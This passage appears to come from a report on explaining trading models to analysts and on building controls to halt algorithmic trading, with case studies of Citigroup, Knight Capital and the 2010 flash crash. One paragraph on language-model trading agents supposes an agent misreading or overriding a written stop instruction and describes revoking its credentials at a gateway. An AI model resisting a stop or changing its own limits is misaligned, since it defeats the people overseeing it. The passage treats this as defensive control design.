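None of these experiments involved traders, but sociologists have studied how staff at trading firms work with models they cannot interpret. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min examined one firm's attempt to explain the forecasts of its deep neural network. They found that the staff's dealings with the system had both anthropomorphic elements (giving a machine human qualities) and technomorphic ones (describing people in machine terms).

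Borch has since written a book about such firms. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), these firms now build models that generate their own trading strategies, and the systems are becoming opaque even to the people who design them.

Saying that a model is "nervous about the recall" is quick, and a trader's colleagues know roughly what it means, but it turns a question about data into one about mood. The analyst may start to discuss whether the model is right to be nervous, when she should be asking whether the recall is new.

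Staff who work on money-laundering controls also deal with large numbers of mostly false alerts. For *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, Gerlings and Constantiou (2022) carried out 23 interviews at a European bank that was testing a model to score alerts. In one test, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts by itself, and in the other, investigators saw the score and made the decision. They found that the explanation people needed depended on who was liable for the decision, which differed between the two tests.

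Something similar is likely on a trading desk. A trader who has to defend an order wants to know why the forecast is sound, while a risk officer who may have to hold it wants to know what could be wrong. Both can use the same facts, but it may be a mistake to give the risk officer a screen that the trading desk designed for itself. However, the bank's investigators had days to work on a case, so the study doesn't show how much an analyst can absorb in a minute.

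### The Citigroup incident of 2 May 2022

Despite many warnings, Citigroup's London trading business made a very large mistake on 2 May 2022. The following account comes mainly from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader set out to hedge part of the bank's resulting exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. It was a public holiday in Britain, and a tool the trader could have used to build the basket of shares was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader therefore used the order system directly and typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

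The trader checked the size of the basket, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1. It multiplied this by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large banks and investment firms, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. One soft limit applied to the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing price data, its warning showed only that the system could not find the value.

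The hard blocks removed 58 orders. A second box then showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This is what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
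| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The execution algorithm worked as designed and began to sell in small slices. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the basket. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Other people could have caught the error. The team that normally monitored such orders had handed over to another desk at 08:48 because of planned leave. Within six seconds of the start of trading, the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering desk passed none of them on. As the market fell, the desk called other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team used software that, according to the PRA, filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. This team sent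 an email at 09:31, after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

At 09:07 a risk screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million, growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30.

The basket traded for nearly 14 minutes, losing an average of about $58,000 a second. The trader took around ten minutes to notice anything wrong, then another three and a half to understand the problem and cancel the orders. A better explanation could have shortened only those last three and a half minutes, while a warning that the trader actually read would have prevented the whole loss.

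The Bank of England announced that the two regulators had fined the firm a combined £61.6 million. The FCA called the pop-up poorly designed, but considered the main missing protection to be a hard block on a basket's total value. The firm's New York desk had had such a block since 2013.

One clear number was not enough to stop the trader, who clicked "OK" on a confirmation box showing $196 billion, about 3,400 times the intended value. Someone who has just dismissed a long list of warnings may no longer be reading carefully. If the box had required the trader to type the intended value again, the system could have compared it with the $196 billion.

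A smaller incident at the same firm in May 2018 had already exposed weaknesses in how its screens displayed alerts. According to the PRA, a desk was due to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it and resubmitted 2 million shares, but didn't see the rejected sale until the market had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed the price up, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The monitoring screen didn't link the two orders or rank alerts by size.

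### A bad and a good alert for the stale article

On the morning of the stale article, an alert about the brewer strategy might look like this:

> **Warning 14 of 23: attribution drift**
> Model 7.3, decision 88213
> PSI 0.65 (threshold 0.25)
> SHAP: momentum 5.0, imbalance 1.0, news 3.0
> *Override all* | *Cancel all*

Every number here is correct, but the alert is nearly useless. The analyst has to remember what a PSI of 0.65 means. The attributions point her to the price feed, which is working. The alert omits the order's size and the article's age. Both buttons also apply to 22 other warnings she hasn't read.

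A better alert uses the same decision record:

> **Brewer strategy is selling 50,000 shares. On a normal morning it sells 30,000.**
> The model treated a recall article as 30 seconds old. The firm first received almost the same text three days ago.
> With the earlier date, the model would sell 30,000 shares.
> Sold so far: 300 shares. Price since the article arrived: almost unchanged.
> *Compare the two articles* | *Hold this order* | *Let it continue*

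The analyst can read this in a few seconds and check it with one click, which matters because the software could be wrong. If the brewer recalls a second beer, it may well reuse the wording of its first announcement, and the software would then label the new recall as old news. With the two articles side by side, the analyst can see whether only a spelling has changed or the new article names a different beer.

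The software can write such a specific alert only for a fault that engineers have anticipated. For an unfamiliar fault, it may be able to show only the first line and the share price. It should then leave the cause blank, since a plausible guess would probably mislead the analyst. It should also leave a field blank when the data is missing. The Citigroup trader might have looked further if the check field had been empty instead of showing −58,000,000.

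### The evidence for each design choice

The better alert reflects several choices, and experiments support some of them more than others:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Show the departure from normal first | Experiment. The warning about unusual apartments helped laypeople correct errors, but it was never a false alarm. |
| Hide the model's workings until the analyst asks for them | Partly experiment. Extra detail did harm in the apartment studies and slowed the fraud analysts, but neither study tested a display that hides it. |
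| Show the age of an input only if it looks wrong | Judgement. Belton and colleagues found that a full list of data made incorrect data harder to spot. |
| Let the analyst verify the claim in one step | Judgement. The Citigroup trader's check failed because it did not use an independent value. |
| Combine related warnings and state their total effect | Judgement, based on the two Citigroup incidents. |
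| Ask for the analyst's own view first | Weak experimental evidence from the third apartment experiment. |

The fraud analysts' suggestions fit some of these choices. In interviews after the experiment, they told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they wanted to know whether the highlighted information was accurate and how it compared with past decisions. They also proposed using the explanations to rearrange the screen so they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction. These requests are sensible, but the same analysts had felt more confident with explanations that didn't help them, so a firm should test such changes before relying on them.

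Asking for the analyst's own view first is practical mainly when she approves trades in advance, because in live supervision the seconds she spends answering reduce the time she has to stop a loss. Before showing the model's proposal, the screen could display the brewer's share price, the current position and recent headlines, and ask whether she would buy, sell or hold. An analyst who remembers that the recall happened three days ago would have reason to question a proposal to sell everything. A firm would still have to reserve the question for large or unusual trades.

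An analyst's own view may be less independent of the model than it seems. In a pilot for their third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before showing them the model's forecast. People who had seen how the simple model calculated earlier prices gave first estimates that were already closer to its forecast. A trader who has worked with a strategy for a year may have learned its method in much the same way. For a large trade, it may therefore be better to ask someone in independent risk who doesn't use the model every day.

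## Building the means to limit or stop trading

An analyst who finds a fault needs a way to act on it. If her only control shuts down everything, she will hesitate to use it over one doubtful forecast. Stopping a strategy halfway through a trade may also make it riskier. A firm therefore needs to build several controls of different strengths before an incident.

### Eight interventions

Firms differ in the details, but a typical set looks like this, from mildest to strongest:

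| Intervention | Typical trigger | Who may use it | How fast it acts | Positions and hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft block | An order near a limit, or a suspicious input | Software applies it, and the trader can override it | Before the order leaves | Unchanged, but it can delay a hedge |
| Hard block | An order over a limit on price, value or size | Software applies it, and no trader can override it | Before the order leaves | Unchanged, but it can reject a hedge |
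| Lower order rate | A burst of orders | Software, the monitor or risk staff | From the next order | Unchanged, but hedging slows down too |
| No new positions | Losses near a limit, or doubtful forecasts | The trader or risk staff | From the next order | They can shrink but not grow |
| Cancellation of open orders | Wrong prices or sizes in orders already at the exchange | The trader or the monitor | Milliseconds to seconds | They stay, and half-finished trades stay half finished |
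| Orderly closing of positions | A strategy that the firm does not want to restart soon | Risk staff, usually with the trader | Minutes to days | The firm closes both together |
| Kill switch | Behaviour that nobody can explain or contain | Named staff, or software | Seconds after the decision | They stay, and the strategy no longer manages them |
| Withdrawal of market access | A firm that cannot stop its own orders, or a client that breaches its broker's limits | The broker or the exchange | Seconds, plus the time to reach someone | They stay, and the firm needs another route to hedge |

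The size limits missed the stale article in the brewer example, but a soft block can use evidence other than order size. If the software holds any order that would change a lot when recalculated with the article's earlier date, the analyst has time to compare the two articles, and a false alarm only delays the order briefly.

Lowering the order rate gives people time to think. In the earlier response-time budget, the fastest faulty strategy lost $10,000 a second and would reach the tolerable loss of $250,000 before anyone noticed the alert. Suppose the software cuts the order rate to a tenth as soon as it raises the alert, after five seconds. The strategy has lost $50,000 by then, and it loses another $1,000 a second during the monitor's remaining 145 seconds. The total is $195,000, which is below the tolerable loss, so a person has time to make the decision.

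If a firm limits the rate of messages to an exchange and counts cancellations the same as new orders, the limit could prevent a strategy from withdrawing its own bad orders. The firm can avoid this by reserving part of the allowance for cancellations.

When a firm uses a kill switch, it should block new orders before cancelling open ones. Otherwise the strategy may replace the cancelled orders within milliseconds. Some orders will fill before their cancellations reach the exchange, so the firm does not know its final position until the exchange has confirmed what happened to each order.

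### When stopping adds risk

Unlike an orderly closing, a kill switch acts abruptly and on everything, but it can leave the firm with more risk. Suppose a strategy holds $50 million of shares and has sold $50 million of index futures as a hedge. If the shares move with the index, gains on one side cancel out losses on the other. To close the whole position, the strategy now sends orders to sell the shares and buy back the futures.

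Someone presses the kill switch when half of the share orders and none of the futures orders have filled. The firm is left with $25 million of shares and a $50 million short position in futures. If the market then rose 2 per cent, the firm would gain $500,000 on the shares and lose $1 million on the futures, a net loss of $500,000. The imbalance existed before the stop, but the strategy would probably have corrected it within a few minutes, whereas now it will remain until somebody acts.

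The firm has three options. Assume that trading futures costs 1 basis point and that selling the shares quickly costs 10:

| Option | What the firm trades | Trading cost | Position afterwards | Loss if the market then rises 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel and wait | Nothing | $0 | $25m of shares, $50m of futures sold | $500,000 |
| Allow only risk-reducing orders | Buys $25m of futures | $2,500 | $25m of shares, $25m of futures sold | About $0 |
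| Close out | Sells $25m of shares, buys $50m of futures | $30,000 | None | $0 |

Waiting costs nothing if the index does not move. If it typically moves by 1 per cent in a day, the unhedged $25 million would typically gain or lose about $40,000 in ten minutes and $250,000 by the same time tomorrow. Buying back half of the futures removes most of this risk for $2,500, so it is the best first step here. The firm can then take its time deciding whether to sell the remaining shares. These still carry some risk of their own, since one of the companies could announce bad news even if the index does not move.

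Closing out makes sense if the firm doesn't trust its reason for holding the shares, but is a poor choice in a market with few buyers. If a quick sale costs 50 basis points instead of 10, closing out costs $130,000 instead of $30,000. The order of the trades matters here too, because a desk that sells the shares before buying any futures doubles its exposure to a rise in the market, from $25 million to $50 million.

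It is easy to build the same mistake into software. Many systems treat an order as risk-reducing if it shrinks the position in the instrument being traded. This rule would allow the firm to sell its remaining shares, even though those shares are all that offsets the futures. It would also allow the firm to buy back all $50 million of futures, which would leave the remaining $25 million of shares without a hedge. The software has to test each order against the net exposure of the whole strategy and stop the buyback at $25 million of futures.

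As with the position alerts, the net exposure figure should come from outside the strategy, in this case from the exchange or the clearing broker. Otherwise, an error in the strategy's own records could cause an order meant to reduce risk to increase it.

Finally, the firm has to decide in advance who or what will send the hedge order, because the market will keep moving while it makes arrangements after a stop. The faulty strategy shouldn't send the order, and the kill switch may block its account anyway. A trader with a separate account or a very simple program that only hedges could send it instead.

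### What the rules require

European rules cover how a firm must be able to stop trading in more detail than what it should do afterwards. Under Article 12 of RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all exchanges. It must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty strategy.

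ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to combine switches and procedures instead of relying on a single switch, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. It also mentions gradual procedures as a way to limit market disorder.

Article 12 covers only orders, so the firm in the example could satisfy it and still have $25 million of unhedged futures. Article 14 partly addresses this. A firm must have a policy on when to use the kill switch and other ways to manage its outstanding orders and positions, and it must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. But the article does not prescribe a method, and a written plan to "manage positions" may not mention hedges.

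Article 15 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. It also requires a throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff re-enables it. That person needs to know why the throttle triggered, because restarting the system without knowing the cause only overrides the control after a delay.

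In its 2026 briefing, ESMA requires hard blocks for these limits and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. According to the copy published by the AFM, a trader should not be able to override a hard block, alone or with another person's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. Risk and compliance staff should take part in any change. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader has to do something active, such as entering the order's details again, rather than the single click that was enough at Citigroup.

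A firm will occasionally have a good reason to send an order it has blocked. Article 15 allows this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, if the risk function verifies it and a designated individual authorises it. The main danger is that exceptions become routine. A firm that grants three exceptions a week probably has the wrong limit, and would do better to change it openly.

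A trader might also get around a block by splitting the order. The hard block in the brewer example rejects any order above 100,000 shares, but three orders of 40,000 would pass both blocks and total 120,000. ESMA's guidance rules out splitting orders to avoid a block, as well as applying limits only to child orders, so the software has to add up related orders.

Article 17 covers the controls that apply after orders fill. The firm must assess its exposure continuously and, for derivatives, limit its maximum long, short and overall strategy positions. If one of these controls triggers, the firm must take appropriate action, which may mean adjusting the algorithm, shutting it down or withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. A test of net exposure like the one in the hedging example fits naturally among these controls, since a check on single orders cannot show whether a hedge is complete.

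American law focuses on who holds the controls. Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the broker must be able to monitor its risk limits directly and must be the only one able to adjust them in real time. A client that reaches its credit limit therefore cannot raise it. *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), published in the Federal Register, describes limited exceptions under which the broker may allocate certain controls to another registered broker that knows the final customer better.

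The staff answers also state that the rule does not apply to futures, so in the hedging example it would cover the share orders but not the hedge. The two may pass through different brokers with different limits, and a stop on one side will not automatically stop the other. Someone at the firm has to be able to see and act on both positions.

### Stopping an algorithm that someone else built

A faulty algorithm may run on an outside provider's computers. ESMA expects a firm's contracts to give it the unconditional ability to monitor, suspend or terminate such an algorithm without the provider's consent or intervention.

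This is a demanding standard. A firm that has to phone the supplier and ask an engineer to switch the algorithm off depends on the supplier's intervention, even if the contract obliges the engineer to help. Under the same briefing, firms that lack direct control over a third-party system can meet technical requirements through contractual promises from the supplier. Such a promise may be enough for something like a testing record that the firm needs next week, but it is a weak substitute for direct control when trading has to stop within seconds.

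The surest solution is to send all the supplier's orders through a gateway the firm controls, which it can close without touching the algorithm. The firm also needs its own record of fills. Otherwise, the only record of how much of the parent order remains may be in a supplier's system that has lost its connection. If the supplier has its own line to the exchange, the firm should have an agreement with its broker or the exchange to block those orders on request.

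American brokers may use risk tools from a third party, including an exchange, but the SEC's staff require the provider to be independent of the client whose orders the tool checks. The broker must also investigate how the tool works rather than just rely on the provider's assurances. In its *Market Access Rule* findings, FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, describes failures by firms that did not understand their vendors' controls and by others that let an exchange or trading system set the financial limits on their orders without their input.

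### Keeping the stop separate from the system

A kill switch that runs on the same computer as the strategy can fail with it. If the program freezes, the button on its screen may freeze too. If the strategy floods the network with orders, a cancel instruction may have to wait behind them. The kill switch therefore needs its own hardware and its own connection to the exchange or broker.

A kill switch needs its own list of open orders. A faulty strategy may have lost track of some of its orders, and a kill switch that uses the strategy's list will leave those orders in the market. A gateway can build the separate list from the exchange's confirmations.

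In August 2025 the FCA published a review of trading firms' controls. *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, a summary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, reports that some firms placed their limits at the server gateway, so that an order over a limit could not leave the firm's systems. The FCA viewed this positively. A gateway can enforce the limits on orders from any strategy, but it is a single point of failure, so the firm has to decide what happens if it breaks. Blocking all orders is the safer default for a strategy without a hedge. For a hedged strategy, the firm also needs the separate account described earlier, on a different gateway.

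With a language-model agent, independence means that the firm removes the agent's ability to trade. The gateway can do this by revoking the credentials the agent uses to send orders. A written instruction to stop is not enough, because the agent may misread it or weigh it against an earlier instruction. The agent should have no permission to change the gateway's limits or issue itself new credentials.

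Every automatic stop also needs a manual backup in case it fails. The Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket, which kept trading in the meantime. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires an exchange to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and can't delete them itself for technical reasons. The exchange must also cancel them after it or the regulator imposes a suspension.

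Phoning the exchange to cancel orders works only if the caller knows the number, the exchange recognises the caller as authorised and both can identify the orders. RTS 6 requires firms to test their communication channels periodically, so that in an emergency people with enough authority can reach each other in time. A firm should test the whole process, up to a confirmed cancellation at the exchange, because reaching the exchange by phone doesn't show that its staff can find the orders.

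### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The stops described so far protect a single firm. On 6 May 2010, stops by many firms at once seem to have made a market fall worse, while a brief halt by an exchange came just before the recovery. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American futures markets, released their final report on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

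That afternoon, a fund manager used an algorithm to sell E-minis, futures on the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the report, gives the main figures. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 pm. In those 13 minutes, all the traders who wanted to reduce their exposure sold about 80,000 contracts, and those who wanted to increase it bought about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the remaining 30,000.

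Many firms were leaving the market because their systems were programmed to pause when prices moved too far. The pause let staff check whether the prices were real and how much risk the firm was carrying. This was sensible for each firm, which could otherwise have traded on bad data, but a market maker that pauses also withdraws its offers to buy. By 2.45 pm, waiting orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had fallen to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of their level that morning.

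In their preliminary findings, regulators said that many active participants had withdrawn, and that the withdrawal of electronic market makers might have worsened the shortage of buyers, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the futures exchange, paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buying interest increased, and the E-mini began to recover, followed by SPY. Slides from the SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to this pause.

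The pause may have ended the crash, but the evidence is one sequence of events, and prices might have turned at that moment anyway. The fund manager's algorithm went on selling into the rising market until 2.51 pm, so the pause did not work by stopping it. If the pause did help, it was probably because it applied to all buyers and sellers, whereas when a single firm pauses, everyone else can keep selling. For five seconds, nobody could sell into a market with few buyers, and traders could place orders at the low price without watching it drop further.

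Five seconds is too short for a person to understand much. In the earlier response-time budget, the monitor needs 30 seconds just to notice an alert. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short if major news had caused the fall. The pause also did not protect individual shares, where a second crisis began at about the same time.

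### Stopping AI agents across a whole market

In 2026, central bankers began to ask whether markets need a similar stop for AI agents. In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify a fall in prices. She said the Bank of England's work with simulated markets can explore possible remedies. One is a guardrail, like a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that could restrict or halt trading across the market if faulty models set off a crash. Others are checking whether markets that use agents are resilient enough and giving agents objectives that include the public interest.

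Breeden asked whether such guardrails are needed. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* went slightly further, describing them as measures under consideration. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has since supported the idea. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported on 30 September that he wanted an AI kill switch before regulation arrives.

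An "AI kill switch" in a market can mean that an exchange pauses trading for everyone, as CME did, or that an authority orders firms to stop only their AI agents. The second option is closer to what the firms did on 6 May 2010, because some participants leave while the rest keep trading. If the agents are mostly selling, removing them should help. But if they also provide most of the offers to buy, removing them will take away the buyers that the remaining sellers need.

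Suppose there are orders to buy 100,000 of a company's shares within 1 per cent of the current price, and agents placed 60,000 of them. A pension fund that wants to sell 80,000 shares would push the price down by less than 1 per cent. If agents were stopped and their orders withdrawn, the fund would find buyers for only 40,000 shares within that range and would have to sell the rest for less. This objection becomes stronger as more firms rely on agents to trade. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, sees agents themselves as a threat to the supply of liquidity. If he is right, an authority might face a fall in prices that could get worse whether it stops agents or lets them keep trading.

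A stop at an arbitrary moment would also leave many firms with unfinished hedges, like the firm with $25 million of unhedged futures. Allowing only risk-reducing orders works well for a single firm, but if 100 firms in that position all bought back their futures, they would need to find $2.5 billion of them in the same few minutes. Their orders, though meant to reduce risk, would make the price jump and create a new disturbance.

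An authority would also have to recognise a meltdown caused by faulty models while it was happening. A sharp fall can be a reasonable response to bad news, and stopping trading would then only delay the fall and trap people who need to sell. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it.

Even finding the agents' orders could be difficult. An agent might choose a new portfolio on Tuesday and leave an ordinary execution algorithm to trade it on Wednesday. If the market crashed that day, a stop on agents would not affect those orders unless each one carried a label linking it to the agent's decision.

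An exchange-wide pause looks like the better starting point because it treats buyers and sellers alike and doesn't require identifying agents. It would still have to cover related markets at the same time, because a pause in shares that left futures open would stop firms from trading one half of a hedge while the price of the other half kept moving.

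## Deciding whether to stop trading during an incident

An analyst usually has to decide whether to stop a strategy before she knows what is wrong with it. A real fault will keep losing money while she waits for proof, but stopping at every suspicion is also expensive because many are false alarms.

### How likely a fault has to be

Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the strategy has a real fault. If it has, stopping now avoids a further loss, L. If it hasn't, stopping costs C in missed profits and extra trading. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × L and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so she should stop when

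p > C ÷ (L + C)

If stopping a faulty strategy saves $1 million (L) and stopping a working one costs $50,000 (C), the analyst should stop a strategy once the probability that it is faulty exceeds about 5 per cent. She should therefore stop some strategies that are probably working properly. Out of 20 stops at this probability, about 19 would be mistakes, costing $950,000 in total, and one would save $1 million.

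An open hedge raises the threshold. In the earlier hedging example, a rising market would have cost the firm $500,000. If the firm counts that full amount as the cost of a mistaken stop, the threshold is 33 per cent. This overstates the expected cost, because the market could just as easily fall and produce a gain. If the firm has the $2,500 order that restores the hedge ready to send, C is only about $52,500 and the threshold returns to 5 per cent.

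Nobody knows p exactly, but the analyst only has to judge whether it is above the threshold. In the earlier alert example, about one alert in 2,300 was real, far too few to justify a stop. When two independent signals agreed, 28 per cent of alerts were real, which is enough to justify a stop that costs $50,000 but not one that costs $500,000.

An explanation helps the analyst decide whether to stop trading by changing her estimate of the probability of a fault. Suppose her estimate is 2 per cent, and the explanation shows her something ten times as likely with a fault as without one, such as a news item with two different dates. Her estimate should then rise to 17 per cent.

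The rule weights every dollar equally. If the loss could bankrupt the firm, it should count for more than its dollar amount, and the threshold should be lower.

### Whether to pause before diagnosing

The analyst can also pause the strategy, find out what is wrong and then decide. Suppose a diagnosis takes five minutes and always gives the right answer. A real fault loses $1,000 a second, up to the same $1 million, and pausing a sound strategy for five minutes costs $10,000. If p is 10 per cent, the options compare like this:

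| Action | Cost if the fault is real | Cost if the strategy is sound | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $1,000,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Stop for the day | $0 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Diagnose while it trades | $300,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Pause, then diagnose | $0 | $10,000 | $9,000 |

Pausing first is better than diagnosing first when p is above 10,000 ÷ 310,000, or about 3 per cent. This is the earlier rule applied to the costs of five minutes. If the pause leaves a hedge open and costs $100,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold rises to 25 per cent, and if p is below that, it is better to diagnose while the strategy trades.

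A faster explanation makes both pausing and continuing to trade cheaper, but it does not necessarily change which is better. If the diagnosis takes one minute, the fault costs $60,000 and the pause $2,000, so the probability of a fault above which pausing is better stays the same. But some costs of pausing do not depend on its length, such as losing a place in the exchange's queue of orders. If these add $8,000, that threshold is about 6 per cent for a five-minute diagnosis and 14 per cent for a one-minute diagnosis. Faster explanations therefore make it reasonable to leave a strategy running a little more often while someone checks it.

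### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, tried to diagnose a fault while its system kept trading. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

1. **Old code.** Knight's order router, SMARS, cut parent orders into child orders. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted filled shares and told Power Peg when to stop, and did not test the function again.
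2. **An incomplete release.** In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new programme for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and no second technician checked.
3. **Unread emails.** From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff. They referred to SMARS and named the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.
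4. **The opening.** When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already filled. Another part of Knight's system registered the fills but did not pass the information to SMARS.
5. **The repair.** Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for unmatched trades, but could not quickly tell where they came from. While SMARS kept trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Power Peg then began to run on those servers too.

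In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, and its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm, the following year. Knight also paid $12 million to settle a case that the SEC (2013) described as the first under the market access rule.

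### What an explanation could have changed at Knight

An explanation could have helped most before the market opened at 9:30, when staff had almost an hour and a half to act on the emails and losses had not yet accelerated. If staff had been told that one server was running a function Knight had abandoned in 2003, they would have known where to look. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the incident by including these emails in its monitoring or by doing a simple second check of the release.

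After the market opened, an explanation could have prevented the harmful repair. A count of child orders by server would have shown that the seven servers with the newest code were working, even though it was reasonable to suspect that code. Technicians could then have disconnected the eighth server.

Even so, they would have been too slow to avoid a large loss. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, Knight's $460 million loss is about $170,000 a second. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $26 million in the 150 seconds allowed by the earlier response-time budget.

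An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account for unmatched trades but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have triggered in roughly the first second. The screen that staff used to monitor positions did not display the limits, and it fell behind when volumes were high. The lack of an automatic block is harder to excuse because Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

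A check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could also have stopped the repeated child orders. Neither control would have required anyone to know about Power Peg. Knight would still have needed an explanation before restarting the eighth server, because otherwise the same fault would have recurred.

The decision should have been easy. Staff could see multibillion-dollar positions that nobody had ordered, so p was close to 1, and an hour without the router would have cost very little in comparison. According to the SEC, Knight had no supervisory procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

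### The first minutes

A fixed sequence of checks saves the analyst from having to invent one under pressure. If p is already above the threshold for a pause, she should pause the strategy before she starts. The last column applies the sequence to the morning of the stale article, when the brewer strategy set out to sell 50,000 shares instead of 30,000:

| Check | Reason for checking it at this point | The brewer strategy |
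|---|---|---|
| Positions, from the exchange or broker | They determine how fast the firm can lose money and which interventions are safe | 300 shares sold and 49,700 left, as the strategy's own record shows |
| Data | The check takes seconds, and bad data can make a sound model look faulty | Prices are current, but the article's two dates are three days apart |
| Recent changes | A new release or parameter gives her a specific suspect | The model and its parameters match the tested version |
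| Limits | Someone may have raised one or entered it in the wrong unit | Unchanged, and the order is below both |
| Execution | Child orders may add up to more than their parent | On schedule |
| Market | It takes longest to judge, and there is nearly always some news that could explain a price move | The price has hardly moved since the article arrived |

If the strategy's record of its position differs from the broker's, the analyst should stop the strategy at once, because its next order will be based on an incorrect position. By contrast, the covering desk in the Citigroup incident started by searching for news about the falling market while the bank's own orders were pushing prices down.

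The data check can itself raise a false alarm. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, describe how fast-trading firms compare each exchange's direct feed with a slower feed that combines all exchanges. During the 2010 flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds were late by about 0.008 seconds on average, but for several stocks its data reached the combined feed more than 20 seconds late. Many firms' systems detected the mismatch and stopped trading. A mismatch shows that one feed is wrong, so the analyst needs a third source, such as the prices of her latest fills, to find out which.

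For the stale article, the decision rule favours diagnosing before holding the order. If the analyst spends three minutes comparing the two articles while the strategy trades, it sells about 1,000 shares too many, which costs £5. If she holds the order for three minutes and the recall turns out to be new, the whole £500,000 order fills about half a basis point lower, which costs £25. Holding first makes sense only if she is already more than 83 per cent sure that the article is old. If nobody looks at the alert, the strategy sells all 20,000 surplus shares, which costs about £100. A soft block that makes someone look within three minutes is therefore worthwhile if it is right more than one time in five.

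Once the analyst sees that only a spelling in the article has changed, she should choose the mildest intervention that deals with the fault. She holds this one order, reruns the model with the article's earlier date and lets the strategy sell the remaining 29,700 shares. If the agency is re-sending old articles about many companies, she cuts off the news feed for every strategy that uses it, rather than using a kill switch, which would also stop strategies that don't use the news.

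### When people stop a sound strategy

People can also stop a strategy that shows no sign of a fault, simply because they distrust it. Researchers call reluctance to rely on an algorithm that outperforms people "algorithm aversion". It is often stronger among experts, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), so trading experience may not prevent it.

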